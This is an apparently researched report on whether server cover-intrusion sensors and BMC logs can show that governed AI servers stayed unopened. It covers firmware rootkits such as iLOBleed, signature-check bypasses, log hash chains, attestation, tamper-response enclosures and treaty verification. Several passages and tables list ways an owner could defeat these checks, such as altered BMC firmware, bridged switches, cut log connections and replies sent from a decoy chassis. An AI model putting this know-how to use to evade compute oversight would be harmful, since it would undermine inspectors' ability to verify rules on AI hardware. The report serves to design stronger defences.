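A customer's post in HPE Community's *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* says HPE support confirmed that the company had patched the underlying flaw in 2017, about three years before the first known attacks. But owners rarely update BMCs. Eclypsium found 7,799 HPE BMCs on the public internet, of which 7,448 were iLO 3 or iLO 4. Newer HPE servers have a hardware root of trust, a component that checks the firmware before it runs. Eclypsium warns that even these can be affected if an attacker can reinstall an older,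 vulnerable version.

### Altered firmware on Supermicro servers

Researchers at Binarly, another firmware security company, showed that a BMC could accept altered firmware even though it checked signatures. A Supermicro BMC checks the signature over certain parts of an update file, and it used to identify those parts from a list inside the same file. By changing the list, Binarly could make the check pass while the BMC installed altered firmware. In *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), Binarly warns that an attacker could also trick an administrator into installing such a file and take over the BMC completely.

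Supermicro needed three attempts to fix this. It released the first fix in January 2025. Binarly bypassed it and found a similar flaw in other products, and Supermicro issued fixes for both problems in September. Binarly bypassed those fixes in October 2025, according to *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026). Supermicro released another set in January 2026, and its notice lists more than a hundred affected products, most of them motherboards.

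Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the January fixes on two motherboards and concluded that they work. In earlier demonstrations on one board, Binarly's code ran at one of the lowest levels of the BMC's start-up process and stayed there after a restart. On the other, it ran whether or not the owner had turned on the root-of-trust feature. These demonstrations still matter to an inspector because they show that a setting described as a root of trust is weak evidence of genuine firmware until someone has tested how it works on that model.

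Ivanov also points out two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, so old, vulnerable firmware versions still have valid signatures, although other checks currently block them. On one of the boards, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier checks ran in a more protected environment. Someone with full control of the ordinary operating system could bypass the new checks.

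Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use of these flaws. In a separate notice, it describes another flaw that requires administrator privileges to exploit. The possible effects include "permanent compromise of the controller".

An owner with an administrator account could have used the Supermicro flaws to install altered firmware at any time before January 2026. An inspector cannot rule this out by asking the owner to install the fixed version and read back its number, because iLOBleed faked both the update and the version number.

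### What altered firmware can do to intrusion evidence

In OpenBMC, software handles every step between the switch and the reader, so someone who can change this software can break the chain at any step. The table separates what attackers or researchers have already done from what follows from the design:

| Effect of altered firmware | How well established |
|---|---|
| Reports a false version number | Seen in real attacks, with iLOBleed |
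| Blocks an update but reports success | Seen in real attacks, with iLOBleed |
| Keeps running after a restart | Seen with iLOBleed, and demonstrated by Binarly on Supermicro boards |
| Changes or erases log entries | Asserted for HPE's log by Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, without a demonstration |
| Ignores the cover switch | Inferred from the design |
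| Reports "Normal" while the cover is off | Inferred from the design |
| Erases the log without a "log cleared" entry or a new erasure time | Inferred from the design |
| Adds an opening that never happened, with any date | Inferred from the design |

The inferences are fairly safe because Binarly could run its own code in the part of the BMC that starts everything else, which is harder than changing how one program treats one pin. The remaining work is ordinary programming for a particular model.

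Eclypsium's account of iLOBleed, Moore's survey and Ivanov's work on Supermicro do not describe an actual forgery of an intrusion record, though a case may have been published elsewhere. Attackers have had little reason to forge these records so far, since someone who breaks in over the network never opens the cover. A successful forgery would also be unlikely to become public. The lack of a well-known case is therefore weak evidence that forging a record is difficult.

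Hiding an opening should be easier than what iLOBleed did, which was to imitate a newer version of the firmware. Its imitation got the login page wrong. Firmware that hides an opening only has to leave out the intrusion entry, because a server that stayed closed has none in its log.

Altered firmware would also weaken the test in which an inspector asks someone to open the cover and checks that the log records it. The firmware could pass this test by recording every opening except those in a chosen period.

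In the earlier ratio, altered firmware can raise *m*, the share of openings that leave no entry, to 1 even if the switch and latch work perfectly. The inspector therefore cannot be more confident in a clean log than they are that the firmware was genuine throughout the period the log covers.

### Opening the server gives access to the firmware

The BMC's firmware chip is usually under the same cover that the intrusion switch monitors, so a person who opens the server can reach the component that determines whether the opening is logged. Using the log as evidence that the server stayed closed is therefore circular, because the log is evidence only if the firmware is genuine, which is certain only if, among other things, the server stayed closed.

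An intruder with physical access also avoids some of the obstacles that a network attacker faces. Moore found that chains of flaws often led to full control of the BMC's operating system, but that changing its firmware was much harder. One obstacle is the signature check that a BMC runs on updates. Someone who writes directly to the storage chip bypasses the update process, so that check never runs. Only a start-up check by a component that the intruder has not altered can then catch the change.

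Even a start-up check can accept old, flawed firmware if its signature is valid. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes such a problem in a different component, the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD patched a flaw there in 2024, but someone with physical access could bring it back by restoring firmware from before the patch. The same could happen to a BMC if its start-up check accepts any version the manufacturer ever signed.

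The circularity matters more if the server has no power when someone opens it. If someone lifts the cover of a running server, genuine firmware can record the opening within about a second, long before anyone could alter the chip. The intruder then has to delete that entry, and cannot recall any alert the server has already sent. If someone unplugs the server first, no firmware is running when the cover comes off. A latch will register the opening, but the BMC reads and resets the latch only when it next starts. If the intruder has changed the firmware by then, the altered firmware can reset the latch without logging anything.

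The latch is just a coin cell and two logic gates and can't send a message to an inspector, so its evidence has to pass through the BMC. It is therefore good protection only against an intruder who leaves the firmware alone.

To alter the chip, an intruder needs firmware prepared for the exact model, the equipment to install it, and enough time inside the server. A lone technician is unlikely to have all three, though a well-funded outsider could supply them. The owner can prepare the altered firmware on a spare server and schedule the work as a repair. The owner may not even need to open the cover, since an administrator who has the signing key or can exploit a flaw like Supermicro's can install the firmware over the network before anyone touches the server. Even the first opening would then go undetected.

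### Defences and the adversaries they stop

Security specialists have a reasonable reply to much of this. Moore recommends switching IPMI off where possible and using only Redfish, blocking the channel through which the host sends commands to the BMC, and giving every device its own username and password. Moore also advises a separate network port for the BMC and, where the layout allows, a separate virtual network for each device. Ivanov adds firmware updates, root-of-trust features and monitoring for unauthorised changes. Their effect depends on who the adversary is:

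| Measure | Outsider | Lone technician | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated management network | Blocks most attempts | Helps only if the technician has no access to that network | No effect, because the owner runs the network |
| IPMI switched off | Removes the 2013 weaknesses and many newer ones | Removes the same weaknesses | No effect, because the owner can switch it on again |
| Host channel blocked | Contains an attacker who has taken over the host | Contains a technician who has only a host login | No effect, because the owner can unblock it |
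| Unique, strong passwords | Defeat guessing and make hashes hard to crack | Help if the technician does not know them | No effect, because the owner sets them |
| Signature check on updates | Blocks altered firmware unless the check has a flaw | Does not cover direct changes to the chip | Works only if someone else holds the key and the check has no flaw |
| Firmware check at every start | Can catch altered firmware that got past the update check | Can also catch direct changes to the chip | Works only if the owner cannot change the check or its keys |

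The network measures are worth having and may be enough against an outsider, but they can fail by accident. On many servers, the host and the BMC share a network port. Kerner explains that after a configuration reset, the BMC may pick up an address on whatever network that port is connected to. An owner can therefore wrongly believe that a BMC is isolated.

Switching IPMI off leaves Redfish running, and the AMI flaw on CISA's list was in Redfish. Moore found twice as many public hosts answering Redfish as IPMI, and reports five flaws in Redfish and related web software, one of which attackers can exploit without logging in. Moore's advice to switch IPMI off is still sound because it removes the weakness that manufacturers cannot patch, but it would not have stopped attackers from using the AMI flaw.

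The most useful measures against a technician keep physical access to servers separate from login access to their BMCs. A technician who can open servers but cannot log in to a BMC will find it hard to remove a log entry, and an administrator in another building cannot fit an interposer. Large companies often separate these jobs anyway. The separation fails if the technician and an administrator cooperate, or if the technician can alter the firmware chip directly.

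The network measures do not restrict the owner, who can use an administrator account to undo any of them and restore it before an inspection. Signed firmware can restrict the owner, but only if another party holds the signing key and the signature check runs somewhere the owner cannot change.

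## Protecting the record from the machine that writes it

An inspector can make the record less dependent on the BMC by keeping a copy of the log elsewhere, chaining the entries together so that deletions show, checking the BMC's firmware from a separate chip, and having the server lock itself when someone opens it. Each measure stops a different kind of tampering, but all four rely on the intrusion switch.

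### Copies on a log server the owner does not control

If the BMC sends every entry to the inspector's log server as soon as it writes it, the inspector will still have the entry if someone later deletes it from the BMC, and can compare the two copies of the log to see that it is missing. BMCs with Redfish event subscriptions can already send entries this way. If the AI server is running and connected, an intruder has only about a second after lifting the cover to stop the message.

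A careful intruder will cut the connection to the remote log before opening the chassis. In *Accountability of Things*, Koisser and Sadeghi (2023) propose a way to protect logs on large numbers of networked devices. They reject plain remote logging because it is secure only with a constant, stable connection, which is hard to guarantee when the adversary can manipulate the device. The owner also runs the network, and can cut the connection by unplugging a cable, changing a firewall rule or deleting the subscription.

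Regular messages solve part of this problem. If the inspector expects a report every ten minutes that the cover is still closed, a missing report is a sign that something may be wrong. DMTF's *Heartbeat Event Message Registry* (2026) defines a simpler message, "Redfish service is functional", which a BMC sends periodically to receivers that request it when they subscribe. OpenBMC's *Implement Subscription Heartbeat Logic* adds this message to the OpenBMC firmware, with a separate setting for each receiver. OpenBMC's *Add Persistent Heartbeat subscription properties* should make the settings survive a restart of the BMC. An ordinary Redfish request can change the interval or turn the messages off, though the inspector would soon notice.

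DMTF's message is evidence only that the BMC's web service is running. It would keep arriving with the cover off or intrusion logging disabled. A useful "still closed" message would contain the server's identity, a number that rises by one with each message, the state of the switch and latch, and whether intrusion logging is on. The inspector also needs to guard against replayed messages, usually by sending the server a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the server must include in a signed reply.

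The interval between a server's messages should be shorter than the shortest chassis opening that would be useful to an attacker. According to an account relayed by Schneier, TEE.fail takes three minutes, so a ten-minute interval might leave time to cut the connection, fit an interposer and reconnect. A one-minute interval leaves much less time, and at that rate 10,000 servers would send only about 167 messages a second.

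When a server stops reporting, the inspector cannot tell whether the network failed or the owner pulled out a cable. Someone may have opened the cover during any such gap, so the inspector has to look for other evidence, such as camera footage or a seal. One server that stops reporting while the rest of its rack continues deserves more attention than a whole hall that stops, although an owner who knows this can take the whole hall offline. The inspector could avoid many innocent gaps by keeping a receiver inside the data centre, where a failed internet connection would not affect it.

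Repairs will also cause routine gaps in the record, because a server stops reporting when a technician unplugs it. At the repair rate assumed for seals, a data centre with 10,000 servers would have about 14 such gaps a day. That is few enough to compare with maintenance records, provided the owner announces repairs in advance.

OpenBMC supports three policies for a receiver that does not answer: end the subscription after a number of retries, suspend the retries, or retry forever. The inspector would want the firmware to retry forever, because under the other two policies a long outage could stop the messages until someone restored them. Even then, an entry that arrives late was stored during the outage on a machine the owner controls, and the owner may have changed it before it was sent.

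### Chained log entries

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different value. In a hash chain, each new value depends on the previous value as well as the new entry:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, h_i is the value after entry i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The last value therefore depends on every entry so far and on their order.

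Simple arithmetic can stand in for a real hash function. Each log entry has a number. To compute an entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The starting value, h_0, is 20.

| Entry | Number for the entry | Value in the full log | Value after deleting the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan failure | 31 | 70 | 70 |
| Cover opened | 55 | 40 | – |
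| Memory error | 12 | 90 | 98 |

Suppose the BMC has sent the inspector the final value, 90, and someone then deletes the entry recording the opening. The inspector recalculates the chain from the two remaining entries and gets 98, which shows that the log was changed. A real function such as SHA-256 produces 256-bit values, so two different logs will practically never match by chance. It also prevents anyone from working backwards from a value to the one before it, which is easy with the arithmetic in this example.

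A chain that exists only on the server gives little protection, because someone who deletes an entry can recalculate the later values. Koisser and Sadeghi prevent this with an outside "notary", which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. At the start of each period, such as an hour, the device chooses a random starting value and sends it to the notary. The device then overwrites each value as soon as it has calculated the next.

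In the example, suppose the network fails after the notary has received the starting value, 20. An attacker takes over the BMC just after it logs the opening, when it holds only the value 40. To remove the opening from the log, the attacker would have to continue the chain from 70, but the BMC has overwritten both 70 and the starting value needed to recalculate it. When the connection returns, the notary recalculates the chain from 20 and finds that the shortened log does not match the chain.

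The attacker could instead truncate the log, ending it at the fan failure to hide what happened afterward. This would also require the value 70, because the notary expects a valid final value at the end of every period. A log with this property is forward-secure, meaning that someone who takes over the device cannot secretly change entries made before the takeover.

Entries made after the takeover have no such protection. The attacker has value 40, which is enough to continue the chain, so they can add false entries or leave out a second opening, and every later value will still be valid. The chain is evidence that entries have not changed since the BMC wrote them, but their accuracy still depends on the BMC's firmware.

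This is a serious limit against the owner, who may have controlled the BMC from the first day, in which case no entry is older than the takeover. Even with genuine firmware, an owner who can read the BMC's memory could copy the value 70 before opening the cover and restore it afterwards. This works only if the BMC has not sent a newer value to the notary in the meantime, so a chain is most useful when the BMC sends values to the notary often. The BMC also has to erase its old values properly, which is difficult on flash storage because changing a file often leaves the old data in place for a while.

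Forward security requires little computation or storage. In Koisser and Sadeghi's design, each device calculates two hashes per entry and stores only the latest value of the chain. In tests, one server acting as notary processed about 700,000 entries a second. The notary keeps about 8 kilobytes per device for each hour, enough to find which second of the log someone altered. For 10,000 servers, that is roughly 700 gigabytes a year.

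An intrusion log may not need this compression. IPMI records are 16 bytes each, so 8 kilobytes holds about 500 records, far more than a healthy server should produce in an hour. An inspector might as well keep full copies. An owner may object that a full log reveals failures and work patterns. Koisser and Sadeghi's devices avoid this by sending only the time and hash of each entry, but then the notary could not tell which entries recorded an opening. A reasonable compromise would be to send intrusion entries in full and only the hashes of the rest.

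Basic, Steger and Kofler (2021), in *Embedded Platform Patterns for Distributed and Secure Logging*, suggest using a dedicated security module, separate from the controller that collects the data. This makes it harder to copy the keys that protect the log. The module does not help if the controller supplies false data, because it protects false entries the same way as true ones.

### Attestation of the BMC's firmware

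To check whether the firmware writing the log is genuine, an inspector needs evidence from a component that the firmware cannot change. This component, called a root of trust, may be a separate chip beside the BMC or a block inside it.

The US standards institute NIST set out what such a component should do for firmware in a 2018 guideline, SP 800-193. According to Aspeed's *Root of Trust Security IC (PFR IC)*, the guideline covers both BMC firmware and the host's start-up firmware, and has three requirements. Protection means accepting only authorised changes, detection means noticing damaged or altered firmware, and recovery means restoring a good copy. These requirements keep the owner's server working after an attack, but a server can meet them all without reporting anything to an outsider.

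An outside report needs measured boot and attestation. In measured boot, each part of the firmware is hashed before it runs, and the hash, called a measurement, goes into protected storage. (Secure boot, by contrast, refuses to run firmware without a valid signature.) For a BMC, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. When the server receives power, the root of trust starts and measures the BMC's firmware.
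2. The inspector sends a nonce.
3. The root of trust signs the measurement and the nonce with a private key that the BMC cannot read.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with the value for an approved version.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), another DMTF standard, defines the messages between the root of trust and the component that collects the measurements. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a working example in the switch trays of GB200 NVL racks. A separate root-of-trust chip attests the BMC's firmware, and others attest the processor's start-up firmware and the chips that connect the GPUs. The BMC collects the signed measurements and supplies them over Redfish. It cannot forge a good result without the signing key, although it could withhold measurements that reveal a problem.

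The BMC stores its firmware on two chips, and the root of trust covers both, so an altered copy on one chip would be detected even if the other copy were clean. But when someone uses the tray's command-line tool without supplying a nonce, the BMC generates one, and an inspector who accepted the result could be looking at an old measurement. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, which covers another product, requires the client to generate a new nonce for every request.

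Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust inside a larger chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. An inspector's own experts can therefore look for hidden functions, but the published design does not show that a particular manufactured chip matches it. Version 2.0 added signatures intended to withstand quantum computers. NVIDIA's switch tray uses ECDSA, an older type of signature that a large enough quantum computer could forge.

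The 2026 picture is mixed, and public documents do not give a full list of AI servers with these features:

- **NVIDIA:** The GB200 switch tray has documented BMC attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in the newer NVLink 6 switch chip and in several network cards. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered attesting a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one system.
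- **AMD:** AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* advertises a hardware root of trust and "continuous attestation at every layer" for its Helios rack, with volume deployments expected in the second half of 2026. It does not name Caliptra.
- **Microsoft:** Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, describes a control module for the company's cloud servers that combines the management controller with a root of trust.
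- **Aspeed:** Lee, in *hw/arm*, reports that the AST2700 family of BMC chips contains a Caliptra 1.2 core.

The four AI trays whose device trees appear earlier use the AST2600, which is older than Caliptra. Their BMCs therefore need an external root of trust, as in NVIDIA's switch tray. Caliptra should become more common in AI servers as manufacturers move to newer BMC chips.

Attestation has limits even when it works as designed. CHIPS Alliance (2026) notes that manufacturers sign BMC firmware as one large image, so a measurement covers all of it or none. The inspector therefore has to approve a new value after every update, however small. This is manageable if a manufacturer publishes a few versions a year, but an owner that builds its own firmware might produce dozens. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense propose measuring each software package separately and listing approved packages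 in a public log that nobody can rewrite. An inspector could then confirm that the program reading the cover switch had not changed, even if the owner had updated everything else.

A measurement taken at start-up also cannot detect later changes to the BMC's running software in memory. It may not cover settings either, so a BMC with approved firmware could have intrusion logging switched off. A good result today is no evidence of which firmware the owner was running last week. The inspector should therefore request attestation regularly, including after every restart, and keep the results with the log.

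The most basic limit is that verifying the firmware does not detect tampering with the switch. If someone bridges a normally-closed switch and then removes the cover, the root of trust still correctly identifies the firmware as the approved version, and the firmware correctly reads 0 volts and reports "Normal". The inspector receives a valid signature and a recent measurement even though the server is open.

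Attestation makes it more useful to test the sensor by opening the cover, because approved firmware will not pass the test and then hide other openings unless its developers designed it to. If attestation is continuous, a successful test is good evidence that the wiring worked that day.

### Locking the server after an opening

All of these measures leave the server running after someone opens it. Tamper response disables the server as well as revealing that it was opened. Lenovo's ThinkEdge servers, which customers install in places such as shops and factories, offer this feature commercially.

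According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkEdge Security*, these servers can have drives that encrypt all their data, with the key in a protected chip. If the intrusion sensor detects that someone has opened the top cover, the server enters "System Lockdown Mode", blocks access to the drive key, and will not finish starting until someone unlocks it. A thief who takes the whole machine, or just the drives, cannot read the data.

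The sensors are off by default, so an owner has to enable them. The protection then depends on who can unlock the server. In one mode, anyone with the BMC's administrator password can unlock it. Lenovo Press warns that someone could reset that password from the host's start-up menu unless the owner has password-protected the menu. In the other mode, unlocking requires an account on Lenovo's online portal. An owner can switch a server from the password mode to the portal mode, but not back.

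The portal is the more interesting mode for an inspector, because if the inspector held the account, the owner could not restart an opened server without asking. This would work without a network connection, since Lenovo also lets someone at the server read out a code and type in the reply. But Lenovo designed the system for owners who distrust whoever is near the machine. The owner can back up the drive key and can probably switch off the sensor before opening the cover. An owner who wants to fit an interposer may also not care about losing access to the drives.

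A tamper response has to allow for repairs. Two of the ThinkEdge models can be fitted with an optional lock and ignore an opened cover while it is unlocked, so a technician with the key can work inside without triggering a lockdown. This is sensible for the owner, but an inspector would want the server to record those openings even without a lockdown. Replacing a motherboard also requires registering the new board's key in the portal.

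A false trigger is more disruptive when it locks the server than when it is only logged. Lenovo's *System Lockdown Mode* explains that some models can also lock themselves when moved. The motion sensor runs on a battery, and if the battery runs flat, the server locks itself even though nobody has touched it. This is the safe way to fail, since an intruder gains nothing by draining the battery, but someone has to replace batteries on time.

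Opening a hardware security module, a device for storing cryptographic keys, erases its unprotected keys if the module meets the third level of FIPS 140-3. These modules have traditionally been plug-in cards or separate rack units that many servers share. Kelly reports that Microsoft put a security module chip of its own design into all new Azure servers in 2025. The chip detects intrusion and tampering, and Microsoft designed it to meet the third level. Kelly does not say whether the chip is connected to the server's cover, so its response may protect only the chip.

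| | Plain log | Lockdown, as on ThinkEdge | Key erasure, as in a security module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra parts | Hardly any, if the server has a switch | Protected chip and encrypting drives | Hardened enclosure and tamper sensors |
| After a false trigger | Someone investigates an entry | The server stays down until someone unlocks it | The keys are gone, and someone must restore them from a backup |
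| After a repair | Someone may have to re-arm the sensor | Someone unlocks the server, and registers any new motherboard | Often simpler to replace the whole unit |
| What the owner can do | Delete the entry | Unlock the server or disable the sensor | Restore the keys from a backup |

The harm from false triggers depends mostly on whether the effect is permanent. In the earlier example of 10,000 servers with one false alarm each every five years, locking a server for two hours after each alarm would lose the owner about 77 server-hours a week, or 0.005 percent of the total. Permanently disabling the server each time would lose 2,000 servers a year, a fifth of the data centre. No owner would accept that, and even a temporary lock could be disruptive if it interrupts a job running on hundreds of other servers.

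*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes protective enclosures for AI chips and gives a useful rule for choosing between tamper evidence and tamper response. Tamper evidence is enough to verify what an owner has done, because it deters anyone who wants to keep cheating secret. Guarantees about the future require a response that disables the chip, since an owner might break the rules openly and accept being caught. By this rule, a plain but reliable record is enough to show whether a server stayed closed.

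The same paper guesses that a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with strong political support. If an AI server costs $300,000, 1 percent is $3,000, which should comfortably pay for a switch, a latch and a small security chip, so the price of parts is unlikely to be the obstacle. Lost working time is more of a concern, which is another reason to prefer a better record over an automatic lock.

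### Connecting the switch to the root of trust

A better design would remove the BMC from the path between the switch and the inspector. In the *Intrusion Detection Guide*'s circuit, the latch's output and reset lines run to the BMC. If both ran to the root of trust, altered BMC firmware could no longer erase the latch's evidence. The design could work like this:

1. The switch and the latch connect to the root of trust. The BMC receives a copy of the signal, so the owner still gets the usual alerts.
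2. The root of trust keeps a count of openings that can only go up. When power returns after an interruption, it reads the latch, adds any opening to the count, and only then resets the latch.
3. Every minute, the inspector's log server sends a nonce. The root of trust signs a reply containing the nonce, the count, the current state of the cover, the state of the latch's battery and the measurement of the BMC's firmware.
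4. The BMC passes the reply on without being able to change it.
5. The inspector compares each rise in the count with the owner's repair records, and treats missing replies as gaps to explain.

Clearing the log would not affect the count. If the network failed for a day, the first reply after it recovered would show whether anyone had opened the server during the outage.

Most of what this design needs already exists. NVIDIA's BMC passes on signed measurements that it cannot forge, and its Redfish interface lets a client request particular measurements by number, so the count could be another measurement. The components that NVIDIA lists for attestation in the switch tray do not include a cover switch, and no manufacturer seems to have announced an AI server that connects the cover switch to the root of trust this way.

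Older servers might not need a new motherboard to gain a trusted processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest that one way to add it is to repurpose or replace the BMC, or the removable module that holds the BMC in some servers. A replacement module could also contain the root of trust, though someone would still have to run a wire to it from the cover.

The latch could still lose its record if someone removed the coin cell. The design could avoid this by borrowing from anti-evidence seals and storing an inspector's secret in battery-powered memory that loses power when the cover opens. This is stronger than a latch or a battery-removal token whose key is on the BMC, but a flat battery would look like an intrusion.

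Several attacks remain even if all of this works:

| Attack | Why the design misses it | What might still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging the switch or holding it down | The root of trust receives a false "closed" signal | Unannounced opening tests, or a seal over the switch and its wiring |
| Entering through a panel with no switch | Nothing that the sensor monitors has moved | Seals or further switches on every route to the components that matter |
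| Fitting an interposer during a declared repair | The count rises by the expected amount | An inspection after the repair, or camera footage of it |
| Tampering before the first inspection | The record begins too late | A thorough examination before the inspector starts the count |
| Extracting the signing key from the root of trust | The attacker can sign any count | A separate key in every server, so that one success does not spread to the rest |
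| Exploiting a flaw in the root of trust, or misusing the manufacturer's keys | The inspector has no independent check on the chip | Open designs, outside audits and a second type of evidence |
| Answering from a different server | The signature identifies a chip, but not the chassis around it | A visit to the server |

The owner could answer the inspector from a different server without breaking the cryptography. They could move the root of trust, with its switch, into an empty chassis that nobody opens, or forward the inspector's nonces to it over the network. The replies would be genuine and the count would never rise, even while the server the inspector cares about stood open in another room. Tying the root of trust to the processors and GPUs would make this harder, for example by having each component check the others' identities at start-up. An inspector on site can also open the server's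 cover and check that the count rises within a minute, although an accomplice could defeat this test by opening the other chassis at the same moment.

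## What the records could prove about governed AI servers

Suppose a company has accepted rules for its AI servers, and an inspector visits in January and again in July. In July the inspector wants to test the claim that each server contains specific chips and that nobody has opened it since January except for repairs the owner declared.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. The inspector has to identify the server and its chips at both visits, because an intrusion log does not list the server's components. The record has to cover the whole six months, including any time without power, and every panel or tray that gives access to the components the inspector cares about. Declared repairs are the most difficult part, because each one is a real opening and the claim does not specify what the technician did inside.

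Even if a server stayed closed, its owner may have broken the rules by running a forbidden program on the unaltered hardware. Evidence that the server stayed closed can therefore only support other checks, such as attestation.

### Purpose-built enclosures in governance proposals

The proposals closest to chassis sensors are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in which a secure processor beside each AI chip checks whether the owner is using the chip within agreed rules. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, lists a "hard-wired chassis-intrusion detection mechanism" among the parts. Its example is an active mesh like those in high-security cryptographic devices, rather than an ordinary cover switch.

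An active mesh is a thin conductor that runs back and forth through the wall of an enclosure. A circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts through the wall. The memo adds a second detector based on radio waves, a power source that works offline, and a mechanism that permanently disables the chip. It sets the demanding standard that nobody should be able to bypass the checks without making the chip permanently unusable. It suggests that such chips could make human inspections unnecessary.

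Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) published the fuller report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the same month. Their main design encloses each AI chip separately, though they mention a server-sized enclosure as an alternative. They expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build than ones that disable the chip, but useful only where someone can inspect the chips.

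In their 2025 technical report, Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging from a single chip to a rack or a whole data centre. They also outline a more modest project, a tamper-evident enclosure that would be ready within one to three years and that owners could add to existing data centres. It would use seals, locks and cameras, and they estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to using ordinary equipment, but its examples do not include cover switches.

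O'Gara and colleagues also suggest building a mesh that senses chassis intrusion into an enclosure around a device, server or rack. Another of their options derives a cryptographic key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure changes the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt its data. This works without a battery. They warn that existing parts may not be good enough, because manufacturers did not design them to resist the chip's own user.

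| | Purpose-built enclosure | Ordinary cover switch |
|---|---|---|
| Area monitored | The whole wall | The position of one panel |
| Without mains power | Works from a battery, or from a key that depends on the enclosure | Misses the opening unless there is a latch |
| Where the signal goes | A processor inside the enclosure | The owner's BMC |
| After an opening | Can erase keys or disable the chip | Adds a log entry |
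| Repairs | Difficult without weakening security | Routine |
| Availability for AI servers | Needs development | Already fitted to many ordinary servers |

The last two rows show why nobody just orders the better enclosure. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. AI chips are harder to enclose because a single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the protective wall. Petrie and Aarne also think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

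Ansari examined 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms, not including chassis sensors. Of the six for verification, Ansari rated only physical inspection "currently deployable". Its weakness is that inspectors cannot always be present. A cover sensor could partly make up for this by recording when the chassis is opened between visits.

Treaty proposals rely on inspectors too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-proof server enclosures and suggests tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes tamper-proof cameras and cites the more than 23,000 seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps on nuclear facilities. Under the draft, owners would have to switch off AI hardware whose use inspectors could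 not verify well enough, and someone would have to keep confirming that it stayed off. If the servers were unplugged, cover switches without latches would record nothing.

### What a clean log adds, in numbers

Call a log clean if every opening in it matches a declared repair. The following figures are illustrative and cover six months:

- The chance that someone secretly opened a given server is 1 percent.
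- A secretly opened server has a 5 percent chance of a clean log.
- A server that nobody secretly opened has a 90 percent chance of a clean log. The other 10 percent have false alarms, which is about the earlier assumption of one per server every five years.

In a fleet of 10,000 servers, the expected numbers are:

| | Clean log | Unexplained entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly opened | 5 | 95 | 100 |
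| Not secretly opened | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Total | 8,915 | 1,085 | 10,000 |

The chance that a server with a clean log was secretly opened is therefore

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0006,

or about 0.06 percent. The clean log has reduced the inspector's suspicion from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,800. An unexplained entry raises it to about 9 percent, so ten out of eleven such entries are still false alarms.

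If the owner can always produce a clean log, all 100 opened servers move into the first column. The chance that a server with a clean log was opened then becomes 100 in 9,010, or 1.1 percent. That is about the same as before the inspector read the log, so the inspector has learned nothing from it.

In practice, an inspector will be unsure whether the owner can falsify the log. The table varies only the level of doubt about this and keeps the other assumptions the same.

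| Chance that the owner can falsify the log at will | Chance that a server with a clean log was secretly opened |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.59% |
| 100% | 1.1% |

A 10 percent doubt about the record nearly triples the remaining risk, to 0.16 percent. A perfect switch would then reduce it only to 0.11 percent, so once the switch is reasonably good, protecting the record matters more than improving the switch.

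Too few alarms would also be suspicious. With these assumptions, about 990 unopened servers in a fleet of 10,000 should have a false alarm in six months. If there were none, the most likely explanations would be missing switches, disabled logging or someone removing alarms from the logs. A careful owner could leave some false alarms in place, but would have to know roughly how many the inspector expected.

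The 0.06 percent applies to one server, but across the fleet, five secretly opened servers still have clean logs. That hardly matters to an inspector looking for the removal of thousands of chips, but an attack like TEE.fail may need only one server.

### Repairs in a fleet of 10,000 servers

Companies do not seem to publish how often technicians take the covers off AI servers, so an estimate has to start from failure rates. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of IBM's hosts crashed each month over two years, and 5 percent in the worst case. The main causes were failed GPU boards, GPU-to-GPU links and memory modules, all of which need repair or replacement.

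At those rates, a fleet of 10,000 servers would need about 200 to 500 repairs a month, or 7 to 17 a day. The earlier assumption of one opening per server every two years gives about 420 a month, within this range. IBM's hardware is now old, and the company counted crashes, not openings. Hardware faults that did not crash the host would add to the total.

Newer servers can fail more often without needing to be opened more often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with NVIDIA B200 chips. That rate would mean about 1,500 failures a month across 10,000 servers, though 17 failures is a small sample. Ten of the 17 produced an error code from the GPU's driver, and the listed remedy for each was a restart, a reset or automatic correction, none of which requires opening the server.

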